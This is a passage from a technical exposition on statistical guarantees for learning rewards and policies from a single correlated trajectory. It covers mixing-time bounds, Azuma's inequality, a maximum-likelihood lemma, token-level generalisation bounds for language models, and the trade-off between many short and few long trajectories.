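$$\Big(\frac{|A|\,\tau_{\text{mix}}}{N}\Big)^{2\beta/(d+2\beta)}.$$

With $\beta=2$ and four coordinates, the exponent is $1/2$, so halving the squared error takes four times as much driving. With 15 coordinates, the number of features in the driving simulator, it takes 27 times as much. The mixing time and the length of the recording appear only as a ratio, so if the mixing time doubles, the recording must be twice as long to reach the same error, however many coordinates there are.

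### A lower bound without the mixing time

Belomestny and colleagues also prove that every method has, for some smooth problem, an expected squared error of at least order

$$\Big(\frac{|A|}{N}\Big)^{2\beta/(d+2\beta)}.$$

The upper and lower bounds also depend in the same way on $\lambda$ and the size of the values. Apart from logarithms, only $\tau_{\text{mix}}$ is missing from the lower bound.

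The proof compares demonstrators whose rewards differ slightly. The road and the traffic respond to both in the same way, so the transition probabilities cancel when one asks which demonstrator produced the recording. The evidence is then a sum over single decisions:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathbb P_\pi\,\|\,\mathbb P_{\pi'}\big)=\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid S_t)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot\mid S_t)\big)\Big].$$

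Each of the $N$ decisions adds to the evidence, regardless of how strongly the states are correlated.

This could mean that the mixing time in the upper bound is an artefact, but the lower bound can't settle the question because it assumes that the density of the next state is at least some $\underline p>0$ everywhere, whatever the current state and action. At each step the process then has a chance of at least $\underline p$ of jumping to a uniformly random state, so its dependence on past states fades quickly. With $\underline p=0.1$ the mixing time is at most 14 steps. All the problems in the proof share the same limit on the mixing time, so a constant factor can absorb the mixing time. The constant in the lower bound also shrinks in proportion to $\underline p$, so the bound gets weaker as mixing slows down. A real car can't satisfy the assumption, since at 25 metres per second it moves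 2.5 metres between samples and can't jump to an arbitrary state. The paper doesn't settle whether the smooth rate needs the mixing-time factor for slowly mixing processes.

An example shows that some such factor is necessary for general classes of policies. Suppose a driver meets 20 kinds of rare condition (fog, roadworks, a procession), each making up 0.5% of all driving. Conditions are redrawn with probability 0.01 at each step, so they last 100 steps on average. In 20,000 steps, conditions are drawn about 200 times, and each rare kind has a 37% chance of never appearing. On average, about seven of the 20 kinds are missing from the recording, and together they account for 3.7% of all driving. If conditions were redrawn at every step instead, each kind would appear about 100 times.

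The driver's decisions are independent given the conditions in both cases, but no number of decisions in clear weather shows what the driver does in fog. If the driver brakes 90% of the time in some kinds of conditions and 10% in others, the learner can do no better than guess a braking probability of one half for any kind missing from the recording. This alone contributes 0.013 to $\mathcal K$, while the total error would be about 0.0005 if conditions changed at every step. The share of driving in missing conditions falls exponentially as the recording gets longer in this example, but a worst-case bound must also cover rarer conditions. If each kind makes up a share $100/N$ of the driving, the error is proportional to the number of kinds times the average duration, divided by $N$, which is the form of the upper bound that includes the mixing time.

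### An average over this demonstrator's own driving

The bound averages the reward error over $\rho^\star$, which weights each state by how often this demonstrator visits it. If a state makes up one step in 10,000, its reward can be off by 10 and add only 0.01 to the mean squared error. The driver in Abbeel and Ng's "nice" style hit nobody, so a small average error over that driver's states would not ensure that the reward for a collision is even roughly right. A policy trained on the learned reward may visit such states much more often, and Zhao and colleagues' coefficient $C^\star$ measures this problem. The target also depends on the demonstrator, because the projection uses the same average to choose among the compatible rewards.

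The projection is also hard to compute because the learner knows neither $\rho^\star$ nor the transition probabilities. Belomestny and colleagues therefore give a version that represents functions of the state with a limited set of basis functions and updates its estimates one transition at a time. These transitions come from a second, independent trajectory of the same length, so the complete method needs two long demonstrations. The resulting error bound includes a term with the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$, which is $10^8$ for $\gamma=0.99$.

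When there is only one recording, a possible way around this is to cut the recording in two and discard a stretch from the middle, as in the blocking argument. For the two-lane driver, discarding 100 steps would add only about 0.00001 to the failure probability.

### Updating the reward while the trajectory is running

Liu and Zhu (2024), in *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner who can't wait for the recording to end. Their examples are inferring where an armed attacker is heading, in time to evacuate people, and inferring an investor's preferences from daily trades. Each observed decision adds a term to the loss,

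$$L_t(\theta)=\gamma^t\Big[-\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)+\frac\kappa2\|\theta-\bar\theta\|^2\Big],$$

where $\theta$ are the parameters of the reward and $\pi_\theta$ is the best policy for that reward, counting the randomness bonus. The second term, with weight $\kappa$, keeps $\theta$ close to $\bar\theta$, a starting guess learned in advance from related tasks. The algorithm, MERIT-IRL, does the following after each new observation:

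1. It improves its current policy by one step, instead of solving for $\pi_\theta$ in full.
2. It simulates this policy twice, once from the demonstrator's starting state and once from the current state and action.
3. It joins the second simulation to the part of the demonstration already observed, which gives a complete trajectory that begins with real behaviour and ends with predicted behaviour.
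4. It changes $\theta$ by one gradient step, so that the joined trajectory scores higher relative to the fully simulated one.

A simpler method would compare only the observed part with a simulation of the same length. Liu and Zhu call this myopic because it treats the latest observation as the end of the task. If a driver moved left to overtake, the method would infer that the driver values being in the left lane for its own sake.

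To deal with correlated observations, they compare the distribution of the state at step $t$ with a stationary distribution $\mu$, assuming that the difference is at most $C\rho^t$ for some $\rho<1$. They analyse the algorithm as if the observations were independent draws from $\mu$, then add an error term for the difference. Correlations between steps do not enter the bound because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, and each square involves only one step. This reasoning treats $\theta_t$ as fixed, although the algorithm computes it from the same observations.

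The definition of $\mu$ also causes a problem. Liu and Zhu define it as the discounted average of the distributions at all steps, but the state's distribution converges to the long-run one. The two agree only if the process starts in the long-run distribution, in which case there is no difference to correct for. If the two-lane driver always starts in the right lane and $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted average puts 54.6% of the weight on the right lane. The actual probability of being in that lane tends to 50%, so the difference settles at 4.6 percentage points instead of shrinking to zero. Defining $\mu$ as the long-run distribution would avoid this contradiction.

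### Regret under discounting

The guarantees concern regret, the total loss of the changing $\theta_t$ minus the total loss of the best fixed $\theta$ in hindsight. For linear rewards, Liu and Zhu bound the expected regret after $T$ steps by a multiple of $\log T$. For other rewards the loss may not be convex, so they use local regret, which sums the squared length of the average gradient at each step. They bound it by order $\sqrt T\log T$. Both bounds grow more slowly than $T$, which would normally mean that the average regret per step goes to zero because the algorithm learns.

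However, the factor $\gamma^t$ in the loss is enough to keep both quantities bounded. In the proof, the gradient of $L_i$ has length at most $\gamma^iG$ for a constant $G$. The average of the first $t+1$ gradients is therefore no longer than $G/((1-\gamma)(t+1))$, and

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big\|\frac1{t+1}\sum_{i=0}^t\nabla L_i(\theta_t)\Big\|^2\;\le\;\frac{G^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\frac1{(t+1)^2}\;\le\;\frac{1.65\,G^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

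for every $T$. The ordinary regret is no different. With finitely many actions the losses are never negative, and if the undiscounted loss is at most $B$, the total can't exceed $B/(1-\gamma)$, or $100B$ for $\gamma=0.99$. A learner that keeps the starting guess $\bar\theta$ forever satisfies both limits. The published rates therefore don't show that the algorithm learns anything from the trajectory, and for large $T$ they are weaker than these constants.

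The discount also limits how much a long demonstration can contribute. If the terms were independent, an average with weights $1,\gamma,\gamma^2,\dots$ would be as precise as an equally weighted average of $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ terms. For $\gamma=0.99$ this is 199 terms, even if the recording never ends. Belomestny and colleagues use a likelihood that weights all decisions equally, so their bound can keep improving with $N$.

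### Experiments with a running trajectory

The experiments are better evidence that the algorithm works. In one, a simulated robot called HalfCheetah must run at a target speed, and the algorithm learns from a single demonstration of 1,000 steps. The true score is minus the total deviation from the target speed. Averaged over ten target speeds, the demonstrator scores −182, MERIT-IRL −215, and a comparison method that has the whole demonstration from the start −209. MERIT-IRL comes close to the demonstrator after 400 steps. Its final score drops to −548 when it uses the simpler comparison of partial trajectories instead of completing the trajectory by simulation.

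In one experiment, a simulated investor trades the 30 Dow Jones stocks for 252 days, using share prices from 2021. MERIT-IRL scores about as well as the investor after observing 140 of those days. In a simulated building, MERIT-IRL learns to reach an attacker's destination every time after observing 80 of the attacker's 140 steps.

For the robots and the stock market, the starting guess $\bar\theta$ came from 50 related tasks, each with its own set of demonstrations, so these results don't show that one trajectory is enough by itself. Without that starting guess, the HalfCheetah score falls to −387, the gap to the demonstrator becomes about six times as large, and the method needs more than 900 steps to come close. The algorithm also makes one update per observation, so a learner at step 400 has both seen more data and done more computation than at step 100. The 400 steps therefore don't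 measure how much data the method needs. Repeating the updates on the first 100 observations would separate the effect of more data from the effect of more computation.

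## Counting single decisions without a mixing assumption

The mixing time in Belomestny and colleagues' bound accounts for correlation between states, but the decisions a driver makes in those states can still be independent draws. A bound can avoid the mixing time by taking the states as given and treating each decision as an observation. It then holds for any recording, however slowly the process mixes, but covers only the states in that recording.

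### Azuma's inequality for one decision at a time

Take a finite set of $M$ candidate rewards, fixed before anyone looks at the data. Each reward $r$ induces a policy $\pi_r$, for example through the model with a bonus for randomness. Suppose that all these policies give every action a probability of at least $\alpha$. The loss of reward $r$ on one decision is $\ell_r(s,a)=-\log\pi_r(a\mid s)$, which lies between 0 and $B=\log(1/\alpha)$. If the demonstrator follows the policy $\pi_E$, the expected loss in state $s$ and the deviation from it at step $t$ are

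$$\bar\ell_r(s)=\sum_a\pi_E(a\mid s)\,\ell_r(s,a),\qquad D_t=\bar\ell_r(s_t)-\ell_r(s_t,a_t).$$

Given everything up to and including $s_t$, the expert draws its action from $\pi_E(\cdot\mid s_t)$, so $D_t$ has mean zero and is a martingale difference. The deviations may still depend on one another, because earlier actions influence later states and so can change the spread of later deviations.

Hoeffding's proof uses independence to turn the expectation of a product into a product of expectations. Here it is enough to take off one factor at a time, starting from the last:

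$$\mathbb E\Big[\prod_{t=1}^{n}e^{\lambda D_t}\Big]=\mathbb E\Big[\prod_{t=1}^{n-1}e^{\lambda D_t}\;\mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda D_n}\mid s_1,a_1,\dots,s_n\big]\Big]\le e^{\lambda^2B^2/8}\;\mathbb E\Big[\prod_{t=1}^{n-1}e^{\lambda D_t}\Big].$$

The past determines the first $n-1$ factors, so they can stand outside the inner expectation, which Hoeffding's lemma then bounds. After $n$ such steps the total is at most $e^{n\lambda^2B^2/8}$, the same as for independent draws. This is Azuma's inequality. Adding up the failure probabilities of the $M$ rewards gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all rewards at once,

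$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\bar\ell_r(s_t)\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\ell_r(s_t,a_t)+B\sqrt{\frac{\log(M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 1,000 candidates, $\alpha=0.01$ and 95% confidence, the two-lane driver's 20,000 decisions give a margin of 0.072, whether they come from 100 drives or one. If each of 100 drives counted as one draw, the margin would be 1.02, which is useless here because guessing "stay" or "change" with equal probability has a log loss of only 0.69. Rewards that induce the same policy count as one candidate, so the ambiguity of the reward doesn't increase $M$.

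### An average over the states already met

The left side of this bound is an average over $s_1,\dots,s_n$, so it depends on which states this particular recording visited. In an ordinary generalisation bound, the left side is a fixed number, the expected error on new data.

Suppose a driver makes 10,000 decisions, all on motorways. The margin is 0.10, and the bound for motorway driving is fairly tight. Two rewards induce the same policy on motorways but opposite policies in town, where one policy keeps the lane 99% of the time and the other 1%. The recording is equally likely under both rewards, and more motorway driving would not separate them. If new drives spend 30% of their steps in town and the learner has picked the wrong reward, the average loss rises by about 1.35, which is 13 times the margin.

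A reward learned from motorway driving can apply in town if its features also apply there. If each candidate reward applies the same weight to changing lanes on all roads, the motorway decisions help to determine that weight for town streets too. This is a good reason to infer a reward instead of only cloning the behaviour. But the inference assumes that the weight is the same on all roads, and motorway decisions cannot test that.

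In the earlier example of rare driving conditions such as fog, nearly all of the policy's error came from conditions missing from the recording. The martingale argument covers only the error in recorded conditions. Bounding the rest also requires a limit on how much of the driver's environment a recording of a given length can miss, and the mixing time provides that limit.

### The likelihood lemma and its borrowed version

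Azuma's margin shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Maximum likelihood does better if one of the candidates is exactly right. This result comes from *FLAMBE* (2020), a paper by Agarwal, Kakade, Krishnamurthy and Sun on exploration in reinforcement learning. They needed it to estimate transition probabilities from data that their algorithm collects with policies that depend on earlier data.

For this reason, the lemma lets the distribution $\mathcal D_i$ of the $i$-th input $x_i$ depend on all earlier examples. Only the response $y_i$ has to be a fresh draw from the true conditional distribution $f^\star(x_i,\cdot)$. For demonstrations, the input is a state and the response an action. Suppose that the finite class $\mathcal F$ contains $f^\star$, and let $\hat f$ be the member with the highest likelihood. Its expected squared distance from the truth on the $i$-th input is

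$$q_i=\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D_i}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(f^\star(x,\cdot),\hat f(x,\cdot)\big)^2\Big],$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The lemma limits the sum of these terms. Except with a probability of at most $\delta$,

$$q_1+\dots+q_n\;\le\;2\log\frac{|\mathcal F|}{\delta}.$$

Agarwal and colleagues prove the lemma by comparing the data with an imaginary second dataset drawn afresh from the same $\mathcal D_i$. A shorter calculation gives the same constant. For a fixed candidate $f$, let

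$$Z_i=\frac{\sqrt{f(x_i,y_i)/f^\star(x_i,y_i)}}{c_i},\qquad c_i=\mathbb E\Big[\sqrt{f(x_i,y_i)/f^\star(x_i,y_i)}\;\Big|\;\text{earlier examples}\Big].$$

1. Each $Z_i$ has mean 1 given the past. Taking off one factor at a time, as before, shows that the product of all the $Z_i$ also has mean 1.
2. By Markov's inequality and the union bound, with probability at least $1-\delta$ no candidate's product exceeds $|\mathcal F|/\delta$.
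3. For $\hat f$, the numerators multiply to at least 1, because $\hat f$ fits the data at least as well as $f^\star$. The product of its $c_i$ is therefore at least $\delta/|\mathcal F|$.
4. Each of these $c_i$ is at most $e^{-q_i/2}$. Taking logarithms completes the proof.

The lemma needs no lower limit $\alpha$ on the action probabilities. With 1,000 candidates and 20,000 decisions, the average squared distance is at most 0.001, which corresponds to an error of about 3 percentage points in the action probabilities. This limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Rounding each of 15 reward weights to one of 1,000 values gives $10^{45}$ candidates but raises the limit only to 0.011. However, the lemma requires one of the candidates to be exactly right, whereas the bound from Azuma's inequality holds even if all of them are wrong.

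In a single trajectory, $\mathcal D_i$ is the distribution of the next state given the previous state and action. For the car in Abbeel and Ng's simulator, it covers positions about 2.5 metres ahead. The sum therefore covers little beyond the states the driver met.

If the inputs are independent draws from one distribution $\mathcal D$, every $\mathcal D_i$ equals $\mathcal D$, and dividing by $n$ gives a bound for a new input. Agarwal and colleagues divide by $n$ in this way, but their examples come from separate runs of the same policy, each recorded at the same step of its run.

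The version in Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, drops this condition. Their paper concerns demonstrators who are still learning, and it cites the lemma for a fixed policy $\pi$ as

$$\mathbb E_{s\sim d^\pi}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{T},\qquad d^\pi(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s),$$

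where $\Pi$ is a finite class of policies and the $T$ state-action pairs come from a single trajectory. One fixed distribution, $d^\pi$, has replaced the sequence of $\mathcal D_i$, and the original lemma does not justify this.

The following example is a counterexample to the rewritten bound. A dispatcher sends a driver at random to the motorway or into town, and the driver stays there for good. In each place the driver keeps the lane with probability 0.9 or 0.1, so there are four possible policies. After 10,000 decisions on the motorway, the learner knows the driver's behaviour there but can only guess about town. A wrong guess gives a squared distance of 0.64 on about half the weight of $d^\pi$, or 0.32 overall, while the rewritten bound is 0.0009 at 95% confidence. For at least one of the four policies, the learner guesses wrong with probability at least one half. The original lemma still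 holds, because after the first step all the $\mathcal D_i$ lie on the motorway.

Fast mixing alone would not make the rewritten inequality hold. With $\gamma=0.99$, $d^\pi$ puts 63% of its weight on the first 100 steps, but a 10,000-step trajectory goes through those steps only once. The inequality would hold if the learner collected the $T$ pairs from $T$ separate runs, recording one pair from each run at a random step $t$ chosen with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$. Each pair would then be an independent draw from $d^\pi$, and $T$ would again be the number of trajectories.

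### Documents and tokens in language models

Researchers have computed bounds of both kinds for language models. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the preceding text. This is behaviour cloning in which the preceding text is the state, the next token is the action and the document is the trajectory.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, chose the document as the sampling unit because the tokens within a document are correlated. They mix the model's predictions with uniform guessing, which keeps every probability above a lower limit, as $\alpha$ did for the driver. They also give a model that takes $C$ bits to store a share of roughly $2^{-C}$ of the failure probability. With $m$ documents, and $\Delta$ for the range of the loss, the margin is then about

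$$\Delta\sqrt{\frac{C\log 2}{2m}}.$$

A small margin therefore requires a model that takes few bits to store. Lotfi and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with far fewer trainable parameters than usual and obtained a bound of 12.12 bits per token for the 124-million-parameter model. Guessing uniformly among all tokens gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token, so the bound is only just informative. The bound for the ordinary GPT-2 of the same size was 70.76 bits per token. Compression made the model much worse, with a loss of 10.53 bits per token on validation text compared with 4.35 for the ordinary model, and its output was often ungrammatical.

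In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues applied Azuma's inequality to single tokens, so $m$ in the formula becomes the number of tokens. This shrinks the margin so much that rounding an ordinary model's parameters after training is enough compression.

| Sampling unit | Model | Text | Bound (bits per token) | Uniform guessing |
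|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | GPT-2, 124 million parameters, compressed during training | OpenWebText, 9 billion tokens | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| Document | GPT-2 type, 849 million, compressed during training | OpenWebText | 12.01 | 15.62 |
| Token | GPT-2, 124 million, rounded after training | OpenWebText | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| Token | GPT-2, 774 million, rounded after training | OpenWebText | 10.47 | 15.62 |
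| Token | LLaMA2, 7 billion, 2 bits per parameter | Amber, 1.2 trillion tokens | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| Token | LLaMA2, 70 billion, 2 bits per parameter | Amber | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The larger models have worse token-level bounds because they take more bits to store. At two bits per parameter, the smaller LLaMA2 model takes about 14 billion bits, and the square root in the margin is 0.064, compared with 0.20 for the larger model. If Amber's documents averaged 1,000 tokens, counting documents instead of tokens would raise the 0.064 to 2.0. Since the loss can range over more than 10 bits, the bound would then exceed the loss from uniform guessing.

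This improvement has the same restriction as the motorway bound. Lotfi and colleagues state that their token-level bound covers newly drawn next tokens after contexts from the training text, but not new contexts. They argue that it is still informative, because many different tokens can follow the same context and memorising the one in the training text would not be enough. They also estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and found a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks. This is weak evidence about new contexts, since larger models in one family tend to improve on most measures together. The document-level bound is looser, but it covers new documents, which is harder to do.

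In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) tightened the token-level bound with a version of Freedman's inequality. Freedman's inequality improves on Azuma's by using the variance of the loss as well as its range, just as Bernstein's improves on Hoeffding's. Let $c$ be the model's stored size per training token, in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and $V$ the number of possible tokens. The largest term in the margin falls from order $\sqrt c\,\log V$ to order $c\log V$. In their worked example, with $c\approx1/9$ and $V=50{,}000$, this term is 1.2 nats per token, compared with 2.6 under the older formula. The whole margin is about 1.8 nats, for a model with a training loss of about 2.

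Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on the Pythia models, starting at 70 million parameters, with about 20 training tokens per parameter. Because the amount of text grew with the model, $c$ stayed constant, and the bounds improved with model size. They acknowledge that they bound only the error on single tokens, and that the step to full sequences still needs to be understood.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, returned to independent draws because they wanted a guarantee for new prompts. In their setting a model answers a prompt and a program checks the answer. With $m$ prompts and $k$ answers to each, the margin is proportional to

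$$\Big(1+\frac1{\sqrt k}\Big)\frac1{\sqrt m}.$$

They used 64 answers per prompt, which makes the bracketed term 1.125. Unlimited answers would lower it only to 1, so any large improvement has to come from more prompts or a more compressible model. For a model with 4 billion parameters, trained on about 440,000 to 2.5 million prompts in each of four subject areas, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy.

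### Actions that depend on more than the recorded state

The argument for demonstrations requires the deviations $D_t$ to have mean zero given the past. This condition fails if something outside the recorded state links one action to another.

Suppose a bus driver can leave a roundabout by two equally good exits, picks one at random on the first day and uses the same one every day after that. If the recorded state contains only the bus's position and the traffic, the policy averaged over all such drivers takes each exit half the time. One driver's 1,000 passes through the roundabout are copies of a single draw from that policy, so applying Azuma's inequality with $n=1{,}000$ to estimate it is invalid.

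An unrecorded mood has a similar effect. If half of all recordings show a calm driver who stays in lane with probability 0.99, and the other half show an irritated driver who does so with probability 0.91, the average is 0.95. A single recording of 20,000 steps gives an estimate off by about 0.04, while 20,000 independent decisions would give a standard error of 0.0015. Plans also link actions. A driver who moves left to overtake and returns five seconds later acts on the time since the manoeuvre began, which the positions of the surrounding cars don't reveal.

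It is possible to restore the zero mean by conditioning on the whole recorded history $h_t$, up to and including $s_t$. The deviation

$$\mathbb E\big[\ell_r(s_t,a_t)\mid h_t\big]-\ell_r(s_t,a_t)$$

has mean zero given $h_t$ for any demonstrator. Azuma's inequality then holds again, but it bounds the average loss under the moods and habits of this recording. The likelihood lemma also needs candidates that use the history, because otherwise the class doesn't contain the true distribution. Adding the last few actions, or the time since the last lane change, to the state may be enough, though it makes the class of candidates larger.

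For text, the token-level bounds already condition on everything earlier in the document, so a writer's hidden plans don't invalidate them. Lotfi and colleagues also measured how much of this history matters. The bound for GPT-2 was 13.9 bits with no previous tokens, 11.1 with one, 9.0 with two, 7.9 with four, and 7.6 with a context length of 1,024. A similar comparison for driving could fit policies with and without recent actions and check which predict held-out decisions better.

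Adding history doesn't help if someone has selected the recordings by how they ended. Suppose a driver turns left at a fork half the time, a fifth of the left turns and none of the right turns lead to a collision, and the dataset keeps only drives without one. Left turns then make up about 44% of the recorded decisions, and the estimate approaches that figure instead of 50% as the dataset grows.

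## Few long demonstrations or many short ones

Someone recording 10,000 driving decisions could collect ten drives of 1,000 steps or 1,000 drives of ten steps. Both datasets contain the same number of states, but in a bound that counts trajectories, their sample sizes are 10 and 1,000. Which dataset is better depends on how much information another step in the same drive adds, compared with a step in a new one.

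### Regression with correlated inputs

Tu, Frostig and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Learning from many trajectories*, answer this question for linear regression. At each step $t$ the learner sees an input $x_t$, which is a list of $n$ numbers, and a noisy response

$$y_t=w\cdot x_t+\xi_t.$$

The data are $m$ independent trajectories of $T$ steps each. Inputs within a trajectory may depend on each other, but the noise $\xi_t$ has mean zero given the past and the current input. The learner computes an estimate $\hat w$ of the weights $w$ by least squares. The error is the average squared difference between $\hat w\cdot x_t$ and $w\cdot x_t$ along a new trajectory, whose length $T'$ can differ from $T$.

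For noise of variance 1 and $T'=T$, the worst-case error is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\frac{n}{mT}\;\text{ if } m\gtrsim n,\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{n^2}{m^2T}\;\text{ if } m\lesssim n.$$

The first rate is the one for $mT$ independent inputs. The second holds for linear dynamical systems, in which each input is a fixed linear function of the previous one plus a random shock. For other processes, a few trajectories may not be enough, however long they are.

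As an extreme case, suppose that $x_1$ is a random draw and every later input in the trajectory is a copy of it. The $T$ responses then average to a single response with noise variance $1/T$. The dataset is equivalent to $m$ independent examples with this smaller noise, so the error is about $\tfrac1T\cdot\tfrac nm$, the same as for $mT$ different inputs. But this requires $m\ge n$. With ten trajectories and 50 unknown weights, there are only ten distinct inputs, so 40 directions in weight space remain undetermined however long the trajectories are.

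### The small-ball condition

The error of least squares depends on the noise and on how strongly the inputs vary in each direction. The noise terms are martingale differences, so they are no harder to handle than the driver's decisions were with Azuma's inequality. The inputs only have to provide enough signal in every direction $v$ to keep $\sum(v\cdot x_t)^2$ away from zero.

Tu and colleagues express this as a trajectory small-ball condition. In the version for whole trajectories, there are constants $c\ge1$ and $0<\alpha\le1$ such that for every direction $v$ and every $\varepsilon>0$

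$$\Pr\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T(v\cdot x_t)^2\le\varepsilon\,\mathbb E\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T(v\cdot x_t)^2\Big]\Big)\le(c\varepsilon)^\alpha.$$

The condition allows a trajectory to have a weak signal in some direction, but very weak signals must be rare. If all the inputs in a trajectory are copies of one Gaussian draw, the signal is less than 1% of its expected value with probability 8%. This process satisfies the condition with $c=e$ and $\alpha=\tfrac12$, which allows a probability of up to 16%.

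The proof then goes as follows.

1. Let $X$ be one trajectory's signal in direction $v$, divided by its expected value. The condition implies $\mathbb E[e^{-\eta X}]\le(c/\eta)^\alpha$ for every $\eta>0$.
2. The trajectories are independent, so for the sum of their signals the bound becomes $(c/\eta)^{\alpha m}$. The probability that the total signal in one direction is weak therefore falls exponentially in $m$.
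3. The signal has to be strong in all directions at once. The number of directions to rule out grows, in effect, exponentially with $n$, so $m$ must be at least proportional to $n$.

Mixing isn't needed here because the average over a trajectory doesn't have to converge to a long-run value. The inputs may even grow exponentially, since too much signal does no harm. With only one trajectory from such an unstable system, least squares can fail to converge, but it works with enough separate trajectories.

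With fewer trajectories than dimensions, each trajectory has to supply signal in many directions. The condition must then hold for shorter windows of $k$ steps, given everything before the window. For a process that mixes, a window of about one mixing time is long enough, and the error is again of order $n/(mT)$ once $mT$ exceeds roughly $n$ mixing times. But a process can meet the condition without mixing. For example, the inputs may alternate between two halves of the space, with a coin flip deciding which half comes first. This process never mixes, because the first input determines which half each later input comes from, but any two consecutive steps cover both halves.

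Features of a driving dataset often violate the condition as stated, because it must hold for every $\varepsilon$. The two-lane driver never enters the right lane in 31.5% of ten-step drives, so the probability on the left side of the inequality can't fall below 0.315, while $(c\varepsilon)^\alpha$ goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ does. Tu and colleagues also give a weaker version that requires the inequality for only one $\varepsilon$, with a right-hand side below 1. This version gives bounds that hold with high probability instead of bounds on the average error.

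### One budget and two test lengths

For $n=50$ and a budget of 10,000 steps, the two rates give

$$\frac{50^2}{10^2\times1{,}000}=0.025\quad\text{for ten long trajectories,}\qquad\frac{50}{10{,}000}=0.005\quad\text{for 1,000 short ones.}$$

The comparison that makes the short trajectories appear five times better is misleading, because each design is tested on new trajectories of its own length, and predicting well for ten steps is a different task from predicting well for 1,000.

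For linear dynamical systems that don't grow exponentially, Tu and colleagues also give rates for test lengths $T'$ other than $T$. The error is $n/(mT)$ times $\max\{nT'/(mT),1\}$ if there are few trajectories, and $n/(mT)$ times $\max\{T'/T,1\}$ if there are many. With the same budget, these rates give the following worst-case errors, again up to constants.

| Training data | Test over 10 steps | Test over 1,000 steps |
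|---|---|---|
| 10 trajectories of 1,000 steps | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 trajectories of 10 steps | 0.005 | 0.5 |

On the same test, the short trajectories are never better in this table, and over 1,000 steps they are 20 times worse. This is because the state can drift far in 1,000 steps, and large inputs then multiply small errors in the weights that hardly matter near the starting point.

These are worst cases over many systems, and individual systems can favour either design. When the input's 50 coordinates are independent random walks, a standard approximation for large random matrices gives an error of about 0.05 with long trajectories and 0.47 with short ones on a 1,000-step test. On a ten-step test, the errors are about 0.0005 and 0.005. Long trajectories give errors roughly nine times smaller on both tests because their inputs are larger, which makes the signal stronger against the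 same noise. Short trajectories do better for the process that copies its first input, because ten long trajectories can't determine 50 weights.

The bound for few trajectories also requires a diagonalisable system. This excludes systems in which one coordinate is a running total of another, as a car's position is of its speed. Tu and colleagues conjecture from numerical evidence that the rate for such pairs of coordinates is $n^4/(m^4T)$, up to a constant. With ten trajectories of 1,000 steps, that rate would be 0.6 instead of 0.025. The guarantee for many trajectories does not require diagonalisability when the test is no longer than the training runs.

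A simulation with five dimensions and 50-step trajectories compared the error from correlated data with the error from independent inputs that had the same distribution at each step. It covered five systems, some slightly stable and some slightly unstable. With ten trajectories, the correlated data gave at most about twice the error of the independent data in every system. With fewer than five trajectories, the result depended heavily on how unstable the system was.

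### Longer drives with the same error rate

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) study how trajectory length affects behaviour cloning in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* The learner chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of policies that includes the demonstrator's own. Suppose first that the demonstrator is deterministic, always taking the same action in the same state. The per-step error is the share of the demonstrator's steps at which the learned policy would act differently. The usual bound on this error is of order $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/m$, where $m$ is again the number of trajectories.

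A longer trajectory contains more decisions, but Foster and colleagues point out that the error need not fall as $T$ grows, even with only two candidate policies. A variant of the earlier dispatcher example, based on a construction in one of their proofs, shows why. The dispatcher now sends 99% of drives to the motorway and 1% into town, and each drive stays where it begins. The two candidate policies agree on the motorway but always take opposite actions in town.

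After 100 drives, there is a 37% chance that none of them went into town. In that case the learner has to guess, and a wrong guess produces errors at 1% of all steps. For at least one of the two demonstrators, the expected per-step error is therefore at least 0.0018, whether the drives last ten steps or 10,000. If the location were redrawn at every step, there would be a 0.004% chance that 100 drives of only ten steps each all missed the town.

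The older analysis of behaviour cloning allows for one wrong action spoiling the rest of the trajectory. If the total reward lies between 0 and $R$, the learned policy may therefore fall short of the demonstrator by up to $RT$ times the per-step error, where $T$ is the trajectory length. With rewards of up to 1 per step, $R$ equals $T$, so this maximum loss grows with the square of the length.

The formula overstates the damage in the dispatcher example. A wrong guess gives a per-step error of 1%, so for drives of 100 steps the formula allows every drive to fail. Only the 1% of drives that go into town contain errors. Dependence prevents the per-step error from falling with $T$, but it also concentrates the errors in few trajectories.

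### Counting trajectories with at least one mistake

Foster and colleagues use this by comparing whole trajectories. Let $\rho$ be the probability that two policies choose different actions at least once during a trajectory.

1. Until their first disagreement, both policies produce the same behaviour. The probability $\rho$ is therefore the same whichever of them is driving, so errors do not multiply when the learner takes over.
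2. A trajectory without a disagreement earns the same reward under both policies. The learner's shortfall is thus at most $R\rho$.
3. If the demonstrator is deterministic, $\rho$ is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions of trajectories,

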